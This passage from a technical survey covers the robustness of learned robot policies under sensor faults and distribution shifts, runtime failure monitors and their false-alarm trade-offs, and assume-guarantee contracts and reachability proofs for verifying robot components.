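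The results for missing data differ too. When Chen and colleagues replaced the whole reported state with zeros, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 6.5% of runs, although random and frozen positions had not harmed it in *LIBERO-RIG*. This may be because the zeros represent an arm position unlike any in its training data, or because they also erased the gripper's state, which Cui and colleagues left correct in their main noise tests. The zeros hardly affected CogACT and three other models.

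In *LIBERO-MOR*, even changes that look harmless lowered success rates by more than 20 percentage points. Light image compression lowered the success rate of the model π<sub>0.5</sub> from 97% to 74.5%, and the slightest change in brightness lowered UniVLA's from 79% to 56%. But Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, found that UniVLA still succeeded in 88.8% of runs under much stronger changes in lighting, so something else in the disturbed *LIBERO-MOR* runs may have lowered success. Chen and colleagues stop every run after 220 steps, while the usual limit for the longest tasks is 520, so a policy that a disturbance merely slows down may count as failing. They describe the same limit for undisturbed runs, however, so it can't be the whole explanation. The comparisons between disturbances in *LIBERO-MOR* are probably more reliable than the absolute losses.

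Delayed commands lowered success rates in both benchmarks. In *LIBERO-MOR*, delays of one, three and five steps left the models with 48% of their normal success rate on average, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 14.5% of runs with a five-step delay. In a pilot for *LIBERO-RIG*, a delay of eight steps, or 0.4 seconds, cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. Dropping up to a fifth of the commands harmed every model in *LIBERO-MOR* less than delaying them did, presumably because the arm pauses when a command is missing, as the track robot does when its reading is zero.

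Cui and colleagues left delay out of their final score because software around the policy can remove its effect by waiting for the arm to settle and then replanning from a new image. That makes sense for comparing policies. In a claim about the whole robot, however, this software is part of the system, so a robot with it tolerates the delay. Waiting works in LIBERO because the objects stay still, but it does not work beside a moving conveyor belt.

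### Several errors at once, and real arms

Both benchmarks use a simulated arm and apply one disturbance at a time. On the track, two errors that are harmless separately can make the robot unstable when combined. With k = 1.5, the robot still converges if its estimator reads 20% too high or its drive goes 20% too far. With both faults, the effective k is 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.16, and the robot moves away from its target. Faults can also cancel. An estimator that reads 40% too high makes the robot unstable, but a worn drive that covers only 70% of each commanded distance brings the effective k back down to 1.47.

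Sawada and Kasahara found that VLA models can fail under combined disturbances when they tolerate each one alone, and can succeed under the combination when a single disturbance makes them fail. They tested six models on LIBERO tasks from 400 fixed starting points, first with each of six disturbances alone and then with all six together. For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle severity, 13.5% of the starting points led to success in every separate test but failure in the combined one, and another 13.75% led to failure in at least one separate test but success in the combined one. These two groups nearly cancel in the overall success rate, which therefore doesn't show that more than a quarter of the outcomes changed. For one model at the mildest severity, three quarters of the failures in the combined test came from starting points where it had passed every separate test.

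Evidence from real robots is thinner and mainly concerns moved cameras. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a real arm on images from three camera positions and tested it with one camera at a time. The policy succeeded in 80 of 90 runs from the familiar positions but only 48 of 90 from three new ones. The loss was greater on tasks that needed more precision. From the new positions, the arm closed a laptop lid in 26 of 30 runs but took headphones off a stand in only 5 of 30.

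The researchers then added a training penalty for predicting different motions from simultaneous images of the same scene. This raised the number of successful runs from the new camera positions to 67 of 90. The study is small, with three tasks and ten runs for each combination of task and camera position. The policy also had no wrist camera, which might have helped it compensate.

Engineers could repeat Cui and colleagues' comparison on a real arm. They can add noise to the position that the policy receives by changing only software, but adding it to the controller's own estimate requires access to the motor controller, which many commercial arms don't provide. Users of those arms can run only the first test, which OpenVLA-OFT passed even with random positions.

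## Situations unlike the training data

A robot can also fail when all its sensors work correctly, because its training did not prepare it for the scene in front of it. Engineers call such scenes out-of-distribution (OOD), although Sinha and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of the term. They distinguish two meanings, one about whole datasets and the other about what a particular trained model can handle.

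### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

A distributional shift occurs when a model is used on data from a different distribution than its training data. Let z be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer for it. A shift can take several forms.

- Covariate shift: p(z) changes, but p(y | z) does not. The drone's vision learned from daytime images, and the drone now flies at night.
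- Label shift: p(y) changes, but p(z | y) does not. A pedestrian detector moves to a country where more people walk.
- Concept shift: the relation between inputs and answers changes. The drone's motors wear out, so a command no longer has the effect that a learned model of the drone predicts.

Label shift matters even though no single image looks unusual. Suppose a detector finds 99% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 1% of the images without one. If 1% of images show a pedestrian, the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 images, and half of its detections are real. If 10% of images show one, it misses ten in 10,000 images, and 92% of its detections are real. A planner tuned in a country with the lower rate to brake only after repeated detections may react too late in a country with the higher rate.

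A concept shift can be just as hard to see. Suppose the track robot's estimator computes distance from how large the target looks, and someone replaces the target with one half the size. From 10 cm away, the new target looks like the old one at 20 cm, so the estimator reports 20 cm. Every estimate is now twice the true distance, which doubles the effective k. With k = 0.5, the robot reaches the target in a single step, faster than before. With k = 1.5, the effective k is 3, and the robot's distance from the target doubles at every step.

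The second meaning of OOD is that an input lies outside a model's domain of competence, the range of inputs for which engineers can trust its answers. Sinha and colleagues call doubt about those answers functional uncertainty. This uncertainty can be high without any shift, because a finite training set may contain too few examples of a rare input, such as a person carrying a mattress. It also depends on how engineers judge the answers. For example, they could judge the drone's vision by how well the drone lands instead of by a general measure of prediction error.

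### Decisions, episodes and retraining

Research on machine learning usually measures how much a model's accuracy drops on unfamiliar inputs that are independent of each other. Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should instead judge the competence of the whole robot. The same wrong answer can be harmless or disastrous depending on when it occurs, and the rest of the robot can sometimes compensate, for example with a second sensor. They apply this argument at three timescales.

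On the shortest timescale, that of a single decision, a robot has to act even when it has reason to distrust one of its models, so engineers need to design the monitor, planner and fallback together. For example, a drone whose vision becomes unreliable might land, but it must not land on a busy road that it can no longer see properly.

Errors can persist throughout an episode, such as one flight. Suppose the drone flies at 10 metres per second, takes 30 images a second, can see a tree from 20 metres away and needs 10 metres to stop. It can miss the tree in about 30 consecutive images and still stop in time. Random misses practically never last that long, but a detector trained only on daytime images might miss the tree throughout its first night flight, like the car's detector in fog. The robot can also cause a shift itself, for example by flying aggressively when its training data came from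 a slow, cautious drone.

The longest timescale is the cycle of deployment and retraining. A small drone can't store everything it records. If it keeps data only from crashes, it will keep very little, because a reliable robot rarely crashes even if its components often make mistakes. Bajcsy proposes using regret to choose which data to keep. High regret identifies the forecasts that led the robot to a worse decision. Retraining on every wrong forecast instead may waste a small model's capacity on human behaviour that makes no difference to the robot.

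Retraining for the best average can also make a robot vulnerable to a later distribution shift. Sinha and colleagues imagine a home robot with ten tasks, whose engineers accept poor sweeping to improve its other tasks. If it succeeds in 45% of sweeping jobs and 95% of all others, its average over the ten tasks is 90%. In a household where half the jobs are sweeping, its success rate is 70%, even though every object and room is familiar.

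### Familiar or unfamiliar, success or failure

Whether a scene looks familiar and whether the robot succeeds are separate questions, so there are four cases.

| | The robot succeeds | The robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar-looking scene | A car stops on a wet road | A car slides on black ice that looks like a wet road |
| Unfamiliar-looking scene | A home robot fetches a cup in a room with purple walls | A home robot drops a type of cup it has never handled |

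A monitor that only compares images with the training data would raise an alarm about the purple walls but not about the ice. The walls may change most of the pixels in every image, but they don't change where the cup is or how to hold it. The ice changes almost no pixels, but if it cuts the braking force to a fifth, a car that normally stops within 10 metres needs 50.

Treating every unfamiliar scene as a failure would also prevent general-purpose robots from doing much of what they are meant to do. *SAFE* (2025), which describes a failure detector for VLA models, cites success rates of 80–90% on tasks from training and 30–60% on new ones. An alarm on every new task would therefore be wrong 30–60% of the time.

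Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, sorted test runs from five tasks into the same four groups. They created unfamiliar conditions by, for example, changing the size of the blocks an arm had to stack. Their two warning scores were higher on average for failures in familiar conditions than for successes in unfamiliar ones, so the scores reflect more than novelty. A detector that measured only how far each image was from familiar ones raised an alarm in 76% of successful runs.

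### A definition for the whole robot

A definition for the whole robot can leave out familiarity and refer only to conditions and outcomes. Let Q be a stated class of conditions, including the usual ones. Let C be the event that the robot completes its task safely, and F the event that it reaches its fallback in time, while the fallback can still work. The robot is robust over Q with failure probability δ if

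P(C or F | q) ≥ 1 − δ for every q in Q.

For a warehouse robot, Q might contain every lighting level from dusk to full daylight, any wall colour and up to ten people in the aisle. Suppose the robot completes 900 of 1,000 deliveries in dim light, stops safely in 99 and hits a shelf in one. If these rates are the true probabilities, the robot meets the definition in dim light with δ = 0.001, even though its vision fails on a tenth of the deliveries.

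The inequality must hold "for every q", so good results in other conditions can't hide bad results in one, as the average over all trips hid the detector's failures in fog. But a robot that stops safely at the start of every episode still satisfies the inequality. The claim therefore also needs a minimum acceptable probability of C, which can be lower in unusual conditions, for example 95% in normal light and 80% in dim light.

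### Good scores that predict little

The probability of C under each condition is easier to measure, but standard tests predict it poorly. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly released models on the standard LIBERO tasks and under six kinds of shift from *LIBERO-Plus*: camera, robot, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. Some of the models are VLAs, and others also learn to predict how a scene will develop. The table gives success rates in per cent.

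| Model | Standard tasks | Average over the six shifts | Worst of the six shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1 | 73.9 | 40.2 (camera) |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9 | 78.8 | 57.0 (camera) |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 75.1 | 38.4 (robot) |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6 | 80.5 | 52.6 (robot) |
| FastWAM | 96.6 | 70.7 | 44.7 (camera) |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 96.5 | 85.3 | 70.6 (camera) |

The model with the highest score on standard tasks came fifth under shifts, and the one with the lowest came first. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.37, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. With only six models, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance, and several of the differences on standard tasks are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The results therefore don't show that better standard scores lead to worse robustness. But a buyer still can't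 choose between these models by their standard scores, which span 1.6 percentage points while the scores under shifts span 14.6.

Wang and colleagues consider only three of the six evaluations, those of π<sub>0.5</sub>, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM, fully faithful to the official procedure. Among these three models, too, π<sub>0.5</sub> moves from last place (effectively tied with FastWAM) to first.

The ranking changes again if systems must meet the requirement under every kind of shift. GR00T-N1.7 drops from fourth when ranked by average success to last when ranked by success under its worst shift, while FastWAM rises from last to fourth. Success varied widely by type of shift, averaging 95% when the lighting changed and 58% when the camera moved. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning produced another ranking, with success rates from 51% to 82%.

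All of these tests took place in simulation and counted only completed tasks. A run in which the arm stopped harmlessly counts the same as one in which it broke a plate, so the scores give no information about F.

### What a runtime monitor can promise

For F, the robot has to detect in time that it is about to fail. Engineers judge a runtime monitor by how many failures it misses, how often it raises false alarms and how early it warns.

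Römer and colleagues built a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar an image is. A small network is trained on images from successful runs to copy the outputs of a fixed, random network, and its error is larger on images unlike those. The second score measures how widely the motions scatter when the policy generates many from the same image. This score stays low when the motions split clearly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, and rises when they point in all directions. The monitor raises an alarm when both scores have been high over recent steps.

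They tested it on two real-robot tasks, after calibrating it on ten successful runs of each. When a mobile robot pushed a chair to a target position, the balanced accuracy was 96%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. The alarm came, on average, after 27% of the time allowed for the task. When an arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape, the balanced accuracy was 85% and the alarm came after 33% of the time.

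Across these two tasks and three simulated ones, the monitor caught 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. A version that needed only one high score to raise an alarm caught every failure but also raised an alarm in 95% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues chose some of the monitor's settings based on results from the same tasks, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

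*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks whether a VLA model's internal signals resemble those from its training data and whether its successive plans agree where they overlap. With π<sub>0.5</sub> on a real arm, the monitor caught 66% of failures in a stacking task without any false alarms. But the published accuracy implies that only about ten test runs succeeded, so the true false alarm rate could still be as high as a quarter. In a task with a drawer, the monitor caught 69% of failures and raised a false alarm in about a third of successful runs.

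Both monitors set their alarm thresholds by conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on the chance of a false alarm. In its simplest form, engineers run the robot until they have 19 successes, record the highest warning score in each, and use the largest of these as the threshold. If a further success comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 successful runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm on the new run is at most 1 in 20.

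This guarantee covers only one of the four cases, success in familiar conditions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that such calibration does not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures or that it will avoid flagging successes in unfamiliar conditions. To guarantee either, engineers would need examples of failure or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions.

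In practice, the false alarm rate can rise well above its target. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tuned a monitor of the type that *SAFE* describes to a 5% false alarm rate. On held-out simulated tasks, it raised a false alarm in 26.5% of successful runs.

They also tested how early a warning has to come. They took 66 failed runs of the model OpenVLA-OFT, restored the simulation at every eighth step and let the robot try again several times from each point. Only 14 of the runs had any point from which, by a cautious estimate, the policy had at least an even chance of success if it carried on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it paused, put down anything it was holding and drew back. In those 34 runs, the last such point typically came at about step 64 of 220. A monitor that detected lack of movement caught 88%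 of the failures, but on average only at step 133.

An alarm at step 133 may be too late to save the task but early enough for a safe stop. Designers therefore need to choose the fallback before they can define what counts as "in time".

### One failure in a thousand episodes

As a robot fails less often, a larger share of its monitor's alarms are false, if the monitor's error rates stay the same. Suppose a robot fails once in 1,000 episodes, and its monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of successful episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, the monitor raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20 false ones, so only about one alarm in 21 is real. Catching every failure would hardly change this ratio. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

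On a robot that fails once in ten episodes, the same monitor raises 95 correct alarms and 18 false ones per 1,000 episodes. It might therefore work well during a robot's first weeks in unfamiliar homes but become a nuisance once engineers have fixed most of the problems.

The 2% false alarm rate also has to apply to whole episodes. If a monitor checks the robot 100 times per episode and each check has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 87% of successful episodes will contain at least one. Keeping the rate at 2% per episode requires a rate of about 0.02% per check.

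Twenty false alarms for every correct one may be acceptable if the robot just slows down for a few seconds. But if the fallback causes an accident once in every 20 uses, those 21 alarms lead to about one accident and prevent at most one. A drone that lands at every alarm could therefore be more dangerous with the monitor than without it.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this balance for a robot that stops and starts again after each alarm. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a restart and 0.1 to the time a typical successful run takes. Stopping a failing run at step 133 instead of 220 then saves about 0.09, while interrupting a run that would have succeeded adds about 1.24. With 14% of runs failing, the movement monitor reduces the total penalty only if its false alarm rate is below 1.01%, and the actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step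 would need a false alarm rate below about 3%.

These limits depend on the type of failure. Every failed run in the experiment ran out of time, so stopping early saved only time. If a failure could injure someone, a much higher false alarm rate would be worth accepting, as long as the alarm came before the injury and the fallback was safe.

### Fallbacks that do not depend on the cause

The definition requires a stated class Q, but the most dangerous situations may be ones nobody thought to include. Sinha and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that engineers generally can't identify everything in a robot's surroundings that affects its learned components, so safety can't be proved without restrictive assumptions.

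One response is to define the fallback's trigger by the outcome to avoid, whatever the cause. Suppose again that a glass stands 4 cm past the track robot's target. Engineers can fit a switch 3 cm past the target that cuts the motor, and check that the robot then stops within half a centimetre. The switch needs no model of what the camera should see, and it protects the glass whether the camera freezes, someone swaps the target for a smaller one, or something happens that nobody has imagined.

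As with the braking car, the normal controller has to leave room for the fallback. With k = 0.5 and estimator errors of up to 2 cm, a robot that starts short of the target never reaches the switch. With k = 1.5, it would overshoot and hit the switch on an ordinary approach from 20 cm away.

This reply reduces the problem of unforeseen situations but does not remove it. The switch works only if its wiring is sound and the robot can stop within a centimetre. A car that always keeps enough clear road to brake needs no list of obstacles, but it needs a correct figure for its braking distance, and black ice makes that figure wrong. Engineers now have to look only for surprises that affect the brakes, which they can examine much more thoroughly than the world. They can also add a sensor for wheel slip.

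This kind of fallback also doesn't provide a probability of success in conditions outside Q. In those conditions, engineers can claim at most that, whatever the cause, the robot won't reach the glass as long as the switch and the motor behave as assumed.

Some bad outcomes don't violate any physical limit. A hospital robot that brings a patient the wrong medicine may move smoothly, keep its distance from everyone and stop in the right room. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their monitor, which can miss a policy that confidently ignores its instruction. Scanning the label at the bedside would catch the wrong medicine whether the cause was a misread instruction, a mislabelled shelf or poor light, but the system would include that check only if someone had listed wrong medicine among the outcomes to prevent.

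## From a requirement on the robot to requirements on its parts

The requirement that the patient gets the right medicine applies to the whole robot, but scanning the label at the bedside turns it into a task for one part. Most requirements are harder to divide. "The robot stops within 3 cm of its target" depends on the camera, the controller and the drive. Different teams often build and test these parts, so they need to know what each part must do and whether a robot built from parts that do it will meet the requirement.

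### Contracts

A contract for a part is a pair (A, G). The assumption A describes the conditions in which the part will operate, and the guarantee G describes what it will deliver under those conditions. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) compares contracts to datasheets, which specify a part's performance only for the right conditions of use.

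*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines contracts using sets of behaviours. A behaviour is the complete history of one run, including every position, reading and command. A contract has a set of assumptions, A, and a set of guarantees, G. A part fulfils its contract if all its possible behaviours in A are also in G. The contract places no requirement on behaviours outside A. Engineers use three operations on contracts.

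- Refinement: one contract refines another if it accepts all the conditions that the other accepts and promises at least as much. A part built to the stricter contract can replace one built to the looser contract.
- Composition: the contract of two connected parts. Both guarantees hold if each part's assumption is met, either by the other part or by the surroundings.
- Quotient: the contract for a missing part, given the contract (A, G) for the whole robot and the contract (A<sub>1</sub>, G<sub>1</sub>) for the parts that already exist.

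In the quotient, the missing part may assume that A holds and that the existing parts satisfy their contract (if A<sub>1</sub>, then G<sub>1</sub>). It must guarantee both G and A<sub>1</sub>. In any run of the finished robot where A holds, the existing parts satisfy their contract, so the missing part's assumptions are true and it therefore guarantees G. The quotient is also the least demanding contract for the missing part that makes the whole robot succeed, because every other such contract refines it.

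### Two good parts and a robot that fails

Suppose two teams build the track robot. If it starts within 20 cm of its target, it must be within 3 cm of the target from the fifth step onwards. The first team supplies an estimator whose error is at most 2 cm if the robot moved no more than 8 cm in the previous step. After a longer move, the camera is still shaking, so the estimate could be off by any amount. The estimator passes the team's tests, which use images taken after short moves. The second team supplies a controller with k = 0.5, which passes tests with a simulated estimator that is wrong by up to 2 cm.

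The assembled robot starts 20 cm from the target and moves 10 cm in its first step, which breaks the estimator's assumption. If the estimator reads 20 cm too high when the camera shakes and is exact otherwise, the robot's next four steps leave it 5, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 cm past the target. The robot misses its requirement at the fifth step, although both parts met their own specifications.

The quotient would have prevented this. Under it, the controller's design can assume a start within 20 cm and an error of at most 2 cm after short moves, but the controller must meet the 3 cm requirement and never move more than 8 cm in a step. The second team could not have inferred the 8 cm limit from the requirement on the whole robot. Reducing k to 0.36 would keep each move within the limit, but the robot could still be 3.9 cm away after five steps. Keeping k = 0.5 and capping each move at 8 cm meets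 both requirements, because the distance is then at most 12, 7, 4.5, 3.25 and 2.625 cm after the first five steps.

*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) describes a similar problem in a simulated warehouse robot that must stay 0.40 m from a worker. Its perception module locates people accurately only while the robot turns slowly enough for the camera image and the laser scan to line up, and its drive follows commands only up to a certain size. The controller must satisfy both assumptions. Tests that replace the other modules with ideal stand-ins can't detect a violation, because the stand-ins work without these assumptions. A language model writes the controller's code from a task description, with no colleagues to point out a missing assumption.

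Feedback makes contracts harder to combine, because each part's promise may depend on the other's. Each team could then blame its own part's failure on the other part. The order of events can resolve this circularity. The track robot stands still before its first image, so its first estimate is good. This keeps the first move short enough for the second estimate to be good, and so on. *Pacti*, a tool that computes composition and quotients for contracts written as linear inequalities, rejects pairs of parts whose assumptions depend on each other's outputs. The small-gain condition resolves this circularity when both promises are numerical limits.

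### When a module states its uncertainty

A forecast of how other drivers will move has no useful upper limit on its error. Deglurkar and colleagues therefore start from a requirement with a probability,

P(C(u) > c) < α,

where u is the output of the whole pipeline, such as a planned path, and C(u) is its cost. The designer chooses c and α, for example so that fewer than 3% of plans cost more than c.

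Many learned modules report an uncertainty σ with each output. This number helps the robot only if it is related to the module's true error e and if the planner responds to it sensibly. Deglurkar and colleagues summarise σ and e in one quantity l, sort situations into types z, and split the probability into three factors:

P(C(u) > c) = Σ<sub>z</sub> Σ<sub>l</sub> P(C(u) > c | l, z) · P(l | z) · P(z).

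P(z) is how common each type of situation is. P(C(u) > c | l, z) is how often the planner and controller produce a plan with cost above c, given l and z. Engineers measure it by running the planner and controller. The remaining factor, P(l | z), describes the learned module. The quotient is the requirement that P(l | z) keep the sum below α.

Suppose a planner produces a costly plan in 1% of cases if the forecast is right, in 5% if it is wrong but marked uncertain, and in 40% if it is wrong and marked certain. Let a tenth of all forecasts be wrong, and let q be the share of all forecasts that are wrong and marked certain. The overall probability of a costly plan is then 0.9 × 0.01 + (0.1 − q) × 0.05 + q × 0.4. To keep this below 3%, q must be below about 4.6%, so the forecaster must mark more than half of its wrong forecasts as uncertain. If the planner ignored the marks, every wrong forecast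 would carry the 40% risk, and the forecaster could be wrong only about 5% of the time.

In the driving system, Deglurkar and colleagues kept each forecast fixed and gave the planner different values of σ between 0 and 1. One planner keeps further away from the other vehicle as σ rises. Higher values made unsafe plans rarer but poor driving overall more common. The two measures therefore lead to opposite requirements on the forecaster, and a forecaster that always output high uncertainty would do well if judged only on safety.

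The lane-keeping planner usually did best under both costs when σ was about 0.5. This is because its formula multiplies the weight on avoiding collisions and reaching the goal by σ, and the weight on keeping to the lane and driving smoothly by 1/(1 − σ). The ratio of the first multiplier to the second is σ(1 − σ), which peaks at 0.5 and is zero when σ is 0. So when forecasts are correct and completely certain, the planner gives no weight to avoiding collisions, a flaw that no test of the forecaster alone could have found.

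In the runway system, l was the gap between the detector's confidence and how often it was right. The simplest tracker that uses confidence scores produced many more bad results as this gap grew. Two other trackers, which use the average and spread of the scores over several images, were less sensitive to it, so a less well calibrated detector could still be good enough with either of them.

The equation for P(C(u) > c) always holds, but applying it to a new module assumes that l and z include everything about the module that affects the planner. Two forecasters may err equally often and by the same distance, yet one places other vehicles too near and the other too far away, so failure rates measured with the first may be wrong for the second. The analysis also treats each pass through the software as open loop, as the same researchers' robustness measure does.

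### Perception contracts

An estimator's accuracy often depends on where the robot is. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes this with a set M(x) for each true state x, which contains the estimates that the perception software may return there. For a track robot whose error can grow with distance, M(x) might contain every value within 0.2|x| + 2 cm of x. A perception contract must meet two conditions.

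- Conformance: in every state and environment under consideration, the real estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the robot meets its requirement whichever estimates in M(x) it receives.

Engineers test conformance on the perception software alone and prove correctness without analysing its networks. Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

Li and colleagues built a contract for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2.3 km away. They fitted M to about 40,000 estimates under varied light, then removed lighting conditions until the correctness proof succeeded. At some sun angles, the proof covers landings in fairly dim light but not in nearly normal light, because glare hides the runway markings. All 30 simulated landings in the permitted conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the excluded conditions violated it.

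Strictly, the proof applies to a landing only if M contains every estimate made during it, but M contained only 92.4% of the sampled estimates. In the 30 landings, it contained 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates, which left an average of about 14 per landing outside the contract. The evidence that these landings were safe therefore comes mainly from the simulations, although the contract did help to find the bad lighting.

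In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use a contract in reverse while a car is driving. Their method infers which true states could have produced each estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. They tested this in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original car violated its safety requirement. The method prevented the violation in 33 scenarios and made the corrected trips 2.8% longer on average. They suspect that the other 12 violations happened because some estimates fell outside the contract.

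### Computing every state the robot can reach

A proof of correctness has to cover infinitely many possible runs. Reachability analysis does this by following a set of states instead of a single one. It starts from the set X<sub>0</sub> of starting states and computes a set X<sub>1</sub> that contains every state the closed loop can enter in one step under any permitted disturbance, then computes X<sub>2</sub> from X<sub>1</sub>, and so on. If none of the sets up to X<sub>T</sub> contains a collision, the robot can't collide within T steps. Unlike a Lyapunov proof, this proof usually covers only a fixed length of time.

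The arithmetic that proved the track robot's 3 cm claim was a small reachability analysis, because it calculated the largest possible distance at each step.

With a neural network in the loop, the exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the software uses slightly larger ones. The proof is still valid if the larger sets contain no collision, but if one does, the result may be inconclusive because the collision may lie only in the added part. For example, if the software rounded each distance on the track up to an even number, it would get 12, 8, 6, 4 and 4 cm and could not confirm the 3 cm claim, even though the claim is true. Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes the states that could lead to it, which sometimes gives tighter results.

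### From a taxiing aircraft to a braking car

If the robot has a camera, the analysis also needs a description of the images that each state can produce. Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly on TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for taxiing aircraft. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a loop in which the network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the centreline from a camera image, and a controller uses that estimate to steer.

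In early work, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) tested the whole loop in a flight simulator, using 30-second runs and Boeing's main requirement that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, then produced a proof for a similar controller. They trained a second network, a generator, to draw what the camera would see from a given position and heading. Connecting the generator to the perception network gave a single network with only four inputs, which existing tools could analyse. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position across the runway's width if its heading error is reasonably small. The aircraft also reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there if it starts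 with a heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead.

Several simplifications made this proof possible. The images had only 8 × 16 pixels and came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out that the controller steered only once a second, so the aircraft rolled 5 metres between steering commands. Katz and colleagues also excluded the generator's most extreme settings, because these often produced unrealistic images. They proved that the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centreline, not within Boeing's 1.5 metres. The choice of runway stretch may also matter, because *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found that the success of a vision-based taxiing controller depended critically on where along the runway the aircraft started.

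Newer tools analyse a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and corrects its braking 20 times a second. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) left 38% of the starting states undecided in a version with grey images. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all the starting states in the grey version and most in a colour version.

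| Case | Image size | Cells of starting states | Proved safe | Unsafe run found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, grey images | 32 × 32 | 10,000 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Braking, colour images | 32 × 32 | 10,000 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The search found unsafe runs in 35% of the cells, but most of those cells would probably be unsafe with any controller. The simulated car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so no controller could stop it in time from about 32% of the starting states. The grey version took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. The colour version had taken 550 hours when the results appeared, and almost all of its undecided cells had not yet been analysed.

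For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues built their own image generator, which takes physical conditions such as lighting as extra inputs. The proof allows these conditions to change arbitrarily at every step within fixed limits, so it covers both lasting changes in the light and flicker. However, the generator learned from simulated images, and no proof relates its images to those of a real camera.

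The colour proof also uses a simpler perception network than the original benchmark. In about ten hours of computing, the tool verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with the original, which estimates distance more than twice as accurately. For now, engineers may have to choose between a more accurate network and one they can verify.

### Where the division into parts breaks down

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) takes the systems-engineering position that learned perception will never be perfect, so designers must build the rest of the system to cope with its errors. For instance, the system can slow down until its camera can identify a distant object. But designers can't easily write down what perception should do, because nobody has a formal specification of "there is a car in this image". In practice a component's training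 data serve as its specification, and they never include every possible input.

Using a generator only shifts this problem, because someone must then show that the generator can produce every image the camera might capture. The National Academies also judged verification to be orders of magnitude behind current perception models. The braking results have not closed that gap, since the simpler perception network in the colour proof has 98,000 parameters and VLA models typically have billions.

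Engineers need to take care when combining guarantees that hold only with some probability. If the camera, planner and drive each break their contracts in 1% of runs, at most 3% of runs contain a broken contract, whether or not the failures are related. A guarantee per image is much weaker. If 99.9% of estimates are within their limits and each run uses 1,000 images, every run may contain one bad estimate or, as with the detector in fog, one run in 1,000 may contain only bad estimates. A contract for a learned part should therefore limit how often runs go wrong and how long a bad period may last.

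Since an end-to-end policy has no internal position estimate, engineers have to write the contract for the policy as a whole, with assumptions about its images and guarantees about its commands. If the policy is small, they can connect it to a generator and analyse the two as one network, as in the taxiing proof. For a large VLA model, they have to rely on tests of the whole robot and separate limits on the model's commands.

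### When one part changes

The National Academies argue that robots in open surroundings must keep learning, because they will meet objects that their training data did not include. But each retraining replaces a part that earlier proofs and tests relied on. Contracts limit how many of these proofs and tests engineers have to repeat, because the correctness proof still holds if the new version conforms to the old contract.

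A better test score doesn't show that a part meets its requirement. Suppose a retrained estimator halves the track robot's average error but reads 5 cm too high under one lamp. Under that lamp, the robot drives towards a point 5 cm past its target and knocks over the glass that stands 4 cm past the target. An unchanged part may also need new tests, because a retrained policy can take the robot into positions where nobody has checked the estimator.

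In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) used simulated robot arms to measure how well an automatic check can decide whether to accept retrained modules. The check rejected all 12 versions that the researchers had deliberately made worse, but also 22.5% of the sound ones. They note that their calibration nearly guaranteed that the check would catch all 12. A second check, which looks for a drop in performance after release, caught 9 of the 12.

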